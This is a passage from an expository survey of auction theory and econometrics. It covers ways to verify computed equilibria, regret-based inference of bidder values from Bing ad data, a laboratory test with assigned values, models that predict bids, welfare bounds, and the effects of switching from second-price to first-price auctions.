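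The solver needs much less computation than a learner for a market of this size. It computes a factor's average profit over all the prompts in a value group at once, whereas a learner processes one prompt at a time. The best possible welfare is 0.768 per prompt, so the 110 models earn at most 0.007 each on average. To guarantee regret of 5% of that, or 0.00035, with 101 factors, exponential weights would need about 150 million rounds for each value group in each cluster. Actual regret may fall much faster, but a target of 0.05, which is reasonable for two bidders, would be meaningless here because it is about seven times the most a model can earn on average.

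Simulating learners has the advantage of modelling how bidders might reach an outcome. The adversarial solver's bidders give up profit just to reduce welfare, which no real bidder would do. Trivedi and colleagues also note that bidders who are still learning, or who follow simple rules, could produce welfare well below or above that of any equilibrium. The 98.8% figure is therefore not a forecast for a newly opened market.

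### Verifying a computed equilibrium

A solver that considers only some strategies can overstate how close it is to equilibrium. *Computing Bayes-Nash Equilibria in Combinatorial Auctions with Verification* (Bosshard, Bünz and colleagues, 2018) calls this the false precision problem. In its extreme example, a program allows only bids of zero and immediately reports a perfect equilibrium, because no allowed deviation is profitable. The five shading factors per model and cluster raise a milder version of this problem. Trivedi and colleagues check whether bids have settled, but not how much a model could gain by shading differently within a value group.

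Bosshard and colleagues separate the search, which can take shortcuts, from the verification, which considers every possible value and bid. The verification can cover infinitely many values because, for a fixed bid, expected profit is a straight line in the bidder's value. The profit from the best reply is the maximum of many such lines, so between any two values it lies on or below the straight line joining the profits at those values. Checking those two values is therefore enough.

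Suppose a rival's value is uniform between 0 and 1 and the rival bids half its value, while the bidder bids 0.25 for every value from 0.5 up to 0.6. The bidder wins half the time. At a value of 0.5, it earns 0.125, the most it could earn. At 0.6, it would earn 0.175, while the best reply would earn 0.18. The bidder therefore cannot gain more than 0.005 by deviating at any value in the interval.

They applied the method to combinatorial auctions, where bidders bid on bundles of items. With two items and three bidders, the median run took 107 seconds, and the program exposed an error in a published equilibrium formula, whose authors then corrected it. With eight items and six bidders, they verified a first-price equilibrium to within 0.0019 in 198 hours of processor time. A more complicated payment rule took 3,921 hours, three quarters of them for verification.

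The proof requires independent values. For correlated values like those in the EmbedLLM market, the program can only check many points and report the largest gain it finds, which may be less than the true maximum. Pieroth and Sandholm (2024), in *Verifying Approximate Equilibrium in Auctions*, add that the bound leaves out errors from random sampling and from imperfect searches for the best reply. Their method accounts for these errors and allows correlated values. It tests a finite grid of alternative bids on sampled auctions and bounds the profit the grid could miss, provided that bids rise neither too quickly nor too slowly with value. With correlated values, its guarantee covers only a bidder's average gain over all its values.

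SODA, the solver behind the equilibrium benchmarks for return-on-investment bidders, has a simpler check. Bichler, Fichtl and Oberlechner (2022), in *Computing Bayes Nash Equilibrium Strategies in Auction Games*, represent a strategy as a table of probabilities for each pair of value and bid, usually on a 64 by 64 grid. A bidder's expected profit is linear in its own table, so a small linear program finds its best reply exactly. SODA stops, often within seconds, when no bidder could raise its profit by more than 0.01%. For single-item auctions, Bichler and coauthors prove that moving from the grid to continuous values and bids adds an error at most proportional to the grid spacing.

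A verified equilibrium may not be the one that matters. Passing the test does not guarantee the predicted behaviour, as the clock auctions of Nelson and colleagues showed, and an auction may have several exact equilibria. In one of SODA's tests, two suppliers bid for a whole contract or for half of it, and splitting the contract is cheaper. Each supplier wins half at a high price in the efficient equilibria, but one supplier wins everything in an inefficient equilibrium. SODA found an efficient equilibrium every time, and the other algorithms also moved towards one. A researcher who relied on these runs would report a welfare ratio close to 1 and miss the inefficient equilibrium.

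## Evidence from real bidders

Some advertisers on Microsoft's Bing search engine bid as if they had almost no regret, but others had far more regret than simulated bidders should be allowed. In a laboratory auction, people with low values bid too much, a mistake that bidders in many simulations can't make. In both cases, welfare can be high even though the bids never settle.

Regret is harder to measure for real bidders than for simulated ones. The calculation needs the bidder's value, which only the bidder knows.

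### Inferring value and regret together

Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015), in *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, look for every pair of value and regret that fits an advertiser's record. A search engine can rerun its past auctions with a different bid from one advertiser and see how many clicks that bid would have bought, and at what cost. For an alternative bid b′, let ΔP(b′) be the change in average clicks and ΔC(b′) the change in average payment. An advertiser that values a click at v has regret of at most ε if

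$$v\,\Delta P(b')\le \Delta C(b')+\varepsilon\quad\text{for every } b'.$$

Suppose an advertiser gets 100 clicks a day for $60. A higher bid would have bought 120 clicks for $90, and a lower one 80 clicks for $40. If the advertiser doesn't regret passing up the higher bid, the 20 extra clicks are worth at most $30, so its value is at most $1.50 per click. If it doesn't regret passing up the lower bid, the 20 clicks it would have lost are worth at least the $20 it would have saved, so its value is at least $1 per click. Any value from $1 to $1.50 is therefore consistent with zero regret. If regret can be up to $5 a day, the range widens to $0.75 to $1.75.

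Some records don't fit zero regret at any value. If the lower bid would have cost only $25, zero regret would require a value of at least $1.75 and at most $1.50. The smallest regret that fits this record is $2.50 a day, with a value of $1.625.

On a graph with value on one axis and regret on the other, each alternative bid corresponds to a straight line, and a pair fits the record only if it lies on the correct side of every line. The set of pairs that fit is convex, because any point between two points on the same side of a line is also on that side. The values that fit any given regret therefore form a single interval, and a program can find the ends of this interval by checking each alternative bid once.

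To pick one value, Nekipelov and colleagues take the pair with the smallest regret relative to what the best fixed bid would have earned. In the second example, the value is again $1.625. At that value, the advertiser earned $102.50 and the best fixed bid would have earned $105, a relative regret of 2.4%. The method assumes that the value stays constant, but not that bids are in equilibrium or that the advertiser uses a particular algorithm. The advertiser's true regret may be higher, because the method picks the smallest regret that fits the data.

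The estimates are almost as precise without the equilibrium assumption. With N sampled auctions, the error in the estimated set shrinks at least as fast as $(\log N/N)^{1/3}$, compared with $N^{-1/3}$ for an earlier method that assumes equilibrium. *Learning and Trust in Auction Markets* (2017) applies the same approach to auctions for ad impressions that arrive at random. Hartline adds that the approach can work even without data on what every alternative bid would have earned, if the bidder explores enough and the analyst knows how likely the bidder was to make each bid.

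### Regret among Bing's advertisers

Nekipelov and colleagues applied the method to one week of data from nine Bing accounts in the same industry. These advertisers changed their bids often, sometimes several times an hour, which suggests that they used software. Each account had many listings, each with its own ad and bid.

In every account, about 30% of the listings had near-zero or negative relative regret, and the rest were spread roughly evenly between 0 and 40%. The records of the first group are consistent with a coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE), but many of the others would fail the regret check that a simulation should pass. Nekipelov and colleagues suggest that advertisers were still learning how to bid on these listings. In one listing with high regret, for example, the advertiser raised its bid during the week. New advertising campaigns also started daily, so the best fixed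 bid for the whole week may have been a poor guide on any one day.

The average bid was about 60% of the inferred value. A simulation that uses such bids as values, as Elzayn and colleagues did, would understate values by about 40%. The ratio of bid to value also varied between listings, so multiplying every bid by the same number would not fully correct the error.

### A laboratory test with known values

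In *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics*, Nisan and Noti (2017) tested the method on people whose values they had assigned. The 120 participants played in 24 groups of five. Each group bid for five ad slots with click rates from 2% to 38%, in one auction per second for 25 minutes. The players in each group had values of 21, 27, 33, 39 and 45 coins per click. Half the groups used the generalized second-price (GSP) auction and half the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) auction. In half the groups for each format, players had to work out their value from their earnings.

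The bids never settled. Players changed them more often as the session went on, even in VCG auctions where they knew their value and could do no better than bid it. The slots still went mostly to the right players. Nisan and Noti put welfare at around 90% to 95% of the best possible, a modest improvement on the 86% that assigning the slots at random would have achieved. Revenue matched or exceeded the theoretical prediction.

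Nisan and Noti measured regret over the second half of each session, as a share of what the best fixed bid would have earned. It averaged 10% to 20% in the four versions of the experiment but depended strongly on the player's value. Players with the highest value had regret below 6%, while those with the lowest value had regret above 50%. The low-value players bid too much, perhaps because they were frustrated at always getting the worst slots. Players received their values at random, so the difference cannot come from their education or character.

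These percentages make the amounts involved look larger than they are. If everyone bid honestly in the VCG auction, the lowest-value player would get the last slot for free and earn only 0.42 coins per auction, compared with total welfare of 38.4 coins.

The table shows the typical error in the inferred values, calculated as the root mean square of the percentage errors.

| Auction | Method | Error |
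|---|---|---|
| VCG | Smallest regret | 23.4% |
| VCG | Average bid | 23.4% |
| GSP | Smallest regret | 25.5% |
| GSP | Best reply to the distribution of rivals' bids | 28.9% |
| GSP | Equilibrium with the same prices as VCG | 30.6% |

Inferring values from regret was at least as accurate as assuming equilibrium, but its advantage was statistically significant only over the last method in the table. Only 13% of the GSP auctions had bids that fit that method's equilibrium without adjustment.

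All the methods were least accurate for low-value players. In VCG auctions, the regret method's error was about 40% for the lowest value and 13% for the highest. Players who overbid look as if they have higher values, so in GSP auctions the method overestimated the lowest value by 37% on average. Averaging over all possible values, with more weight on those that imply less regret, made the estimates significantly more accurate.

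### Simulations that ban overbidding

Several of the earlier simulations forbid bids above value. This rules out the mistake that the low-value players made, and it can bias revenue downwards. If the laboratory's lowest-value player bids 26 instead of 21 in the VCG auction and everyone else bids their true value, the player still gets the last slot for free and welfare is unchanged. But each of the other four players pays more, and revenue rises by 7%. In a VCG auction like this one, simulated revenue under the ban can never exceed the revenue from honest bidding.

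The low-value learner in Kolumbus and Nisan's second-price simulation erred in the opposite direction, and revenue fell by almost half. A seller who used that simulation to predict how people bid could therefore get even the direction of their bidding errors wrong.

Letting simulated bidders bid above their value would not be enough to reproduce the laboratory results, because a no-regret learner gives up overbids that lose money, while the low-value players kept overbidding. To model people, a researcher could instead make some bidders overbid by the amounts seen in the laboratory and measure how revenue changes.

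The welfare guarantees for second-price and GSP auctions also assume that nobody overbids. The laboratory bidders did overbid, but welfare stayed well above the guaranteed minimum.

It is less clear whether firms overbid. Nekipelov and colleagues inferred that very few Bing listings had average bids above value, but their method could hide overbidding by overestimating values. In the laboratory GSP auctions, the inferred values of the lowest-value players were 37% too high. With an error of that size, a bid of 60% of the inferred value is 82% of the true value.

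### Predicting the next bid

Low regret limits how much a bidder can be losing but does not determine its next bid. Noti and Syrgkanis (2020), in *Bid Prediction in Repeated Auctions with Learning*, tested which learning rules best predict real bids. They used two weeks of BingAds data on thousands of bidders for 13 popular keywords and averaged each bidder's bids by hour. They estimated each bidder's value from its regret, then fitted learning rules to its past bids.

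Under the simplest rule, a bidder makes the bid that would have earned the most in the previous hour. Online gradient descent changes the bid more gradually, by an amount proportional to how fast profit would have risen with a slightly higher bid. Noti and Syrgkanis compared these and other rules with standard forecasting models, which use only past bids and, in one case, the time of day.

In the first of two tests, the models predicted bids in the last 10% of each bidder's hours, about 20 hours on average. In the second, they learned from night-time bids and predicted bids in the next 12 daytime hours, on days when daytime bids were clearly higher than night-time bids. The table shows the average percentage error, excluding outliers. The two columns cover different numbers of hours, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful.

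| Model | Last 10% of hours | Day bids after night training |
|---|---|---|
| Online gradient descent | 12.0% | 16.5% |
| Best reply with a penalty for large changes | 11.8% | 17.3% |
| Best reply to recent hours, with a penalty for high bids | 15.2% | 17.2% |
| Best fixed bid so far | 23.8% | 16.8% |
| Best reply to the previous hour | 27.4% | 19.7% |
| Random forest | 10.4% | 20.3% |
| Linear model of the last two bids | 10.7% | 22.1% |
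| Prophet, a time-series model | 11.4% | 19.1% |
| Neural network | 11.7% | 22.6% |

Gradient descent was the best model in the second test and nearly matched the best learning rule in the first. When it predicted only one hour ahead and saw each real bid afterwards, its error was 8.0% in the first test and 8.6% in the second.

Part of gradient descent's advantage in the second test came from data on how clicks and prices changed during the day, which the learning rules used and the forecasting models did not. When Noti and Syrgkanis gave the neural network this data too, its error fell to only slightly above that of gradient descent. In the first test, a penalty for large changes more than halved the error of the best-reply rule, which suggests that bidders mostly adjust their bids gradually.

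These results support simulating bidders who learn slowly from what other bids would have earned. They do not show that exponential weights is the right rule, because Noti and Syrgkanis did not test it. They also do not show how bidders would respond to a new auction format, because the second test covered only the usual change from night to day.

Besides profit from clicks, the bidders may also want visibility. Adding a preference for a certain level of visibility to the gradient rule cut the median error from 9.3% to 7.8% in the first test and improved predictions for 68% of bidders. If advertisers value visibility as well as clicks, a simulation that counts only clicks measures welfare incorrectly.

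### Bounding welfare without inferring values

Hoy, Nekipelov and Syrgkanis (2015), in *Robust Data-Driven Guarantees in Auctions*, estimate efficiency from bids without assigning a value to any bidder. They look for a lower limit on welfare that holds for all values that could have produced the observed bids, in four steps:

1. Rerun the auctions to find how many clicks each bidder could have bought with every possible bid, and at what cost.
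2. For each bidder i, find $\tau_i(z)$, the lowest average price per click at which it could have bought at least z clicks. Add up these prices to get the threshold $T_i(x)=\int_0^x\tau_i(z)\,dz$.
3. Find the allocation of clicks with the highest total threshold, and divide that total by the seller's revenue. Call the result μ.
4. The welfare ratio is at least $(1-e^{-\mu})/\mu$.

The guarantee is 0.79 when μ is 0.5, 0.63 when it is 1 and 0.32 when it is 3. High revenue relative to the prices bidders faced therefore implies high efficiency.

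The reason is that a bidder with no regret must either earn a good profit or face high prices. If it values a click at v and earns u, buying z clicks cannot have been more profitable, so $\tau_i(z)$ is at least v − u/z. Adding up over z from 0 to x, and taking the worst possible u, gives

$$u+\frac{T_i(x)}{\mu}\;\ge\;\frac{1-e^{-\mu}}{\mu}\,v\,x .$$

Let x be the number of clicks each bidder would get in the best allocation. Summed over all bidders, the left side is at most total profit plus revenue, which is the welfare achieved, and the right side is the guaranteed share of the best possible welfare. μ can be computed without knowing the bidders' values, although they appear in the proof.

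The bound is cautious for a first-price auction between two bidders with values uniform between 0 and 1, where the true welfare ratio is 1. Both bid half their values, so winning with probability z costs z/2 per unit, and T(x) = x²/4. The highest total threshold is 1/4 and revenue is 1/3, so μ is 0.75 and the guarantee is 0.70. A refinement by Hoy and colleagues raises the guarantee to 0.82 by replacing the worst possible u with the profits bidders could have made at each value.

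They applied the method to a week of Bing auctions for 11 search phrases. Step 3 is NP-hard when an ad's chance of a click varies between auctions, so they used an upper bound on the total threshold, which lowers the guarantee. The table also shows the best guarantee an exact solution could have given. The last column compares welfare with an easier benchmark, the best allocation that does not adapt to these variations.

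| Search phrases | Guaranteed welfare ratio | Limit with an exact solution | Guarantee against the easier benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine phrases | 0.57–0.67 | 0.76–0.83 | 0.78–0.83 |
| Phrase 3 | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| Phrase 4 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.51 |

For nine phrases, the guarantee is far above 0.34, the theoretical guarantee for GSP auctions with random values and no overbidding. For the other two, it is below 0.34. These lower guarantees don't contradict the theory, because Bing could rank ads by a score other than their chance of a click, which the theoretical result doesn't cover. A low guarantee also doesn't show that much welfare was lost, because the bids may fit both efficient and inefficient outcomes.

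The theorem on sampling error is too weak to show how accurate these figures are. The paper's abstract describes an error that falls with the square root of the number of auctions, but the theorem allows a much slower rate, which depends on the number of bidders n and the number d of other auction details that vary. Ignoring logarithmic factors and the direct effect of n, the error it allows shrinks in proportion to

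$$T^{-1/(2(n+d))}$$

for T auctions. With five bidders and five varying details, halving this error would take about a million times as many auctions. The actual error may be much smaller, but the table of Bing results gives no margins of error. The guarantee also assumes that bidders either have independent random values and play a Bayes-Nash equilibrium, or have fixed values and no regret. Hoy and colleagues show that it weakens gradually if bidders have some regret. That matters here, since many of the listings in the earlier Bing study had substantial regret.

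Hoy and colleagues use "empirical price of anarchy" to mean the worst welfare ratio consistent with the bids, while Elzayn and colleagues use it to mean the welfare ratio of a simulation. In a simulation, the researcher knows every bidder's value and can measure the welfare ratio directly. Hoy and colleagues do not know the values, so a guarantee of 0.67 means that the real auction achieved at least 0.67, if their assumptions hold. Comparing this guarantee with a simulated ratio of 0.95 therefore does not show whether the simulated auction was more efficient. A researcher could compute both numbers from the same simulated bids to see how much the guarantee understates welfare.

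### What happened when publishers changed format

A change in auction format in a real market is a more demanding test because bidders have to learn new rules. *Bidders' Responses to Auction Format Change in Internet Display Advertising Auctions* (2021) studies publishers that moved from second-price to first-price auctions at different times. It compares price changes at publishers that had switched with those at publishers that had not yet switched.

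Prices rose after the switch, which suggests that advertisers did not shade their bids enough at first. For publishers that switched later, the increase tended to fade over time, as it would if bidders were learning to shade. The estimated size of this decline depended on the statistical model.

The first effect could be large. With two bidders whose values are uniform between 0 and 1, revenue would double from 1/3 to 2/3 if they kept bidding their true values after the switch, then return to 1/3 once they learned to shade their bids.

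Most of the simulations described here would miss this temporary gain because they start each format with new learners and usually report revenue from the end of the run. To imitate a real switch, a researcher could train the learners in a second-price auction, change the payment rule and record revenue from the first round after the change.

In simulations by Bichler and colleagues, first-price auctions earned much less than second-price auctions if bidders maximised return on investment, but about the same if they maximised profit. The price increase in the field data faded towards zero, which fits profit maximisers better. But prices might still have been falling when the data ended, so the field study does not rule out a long-run loss of revenue.
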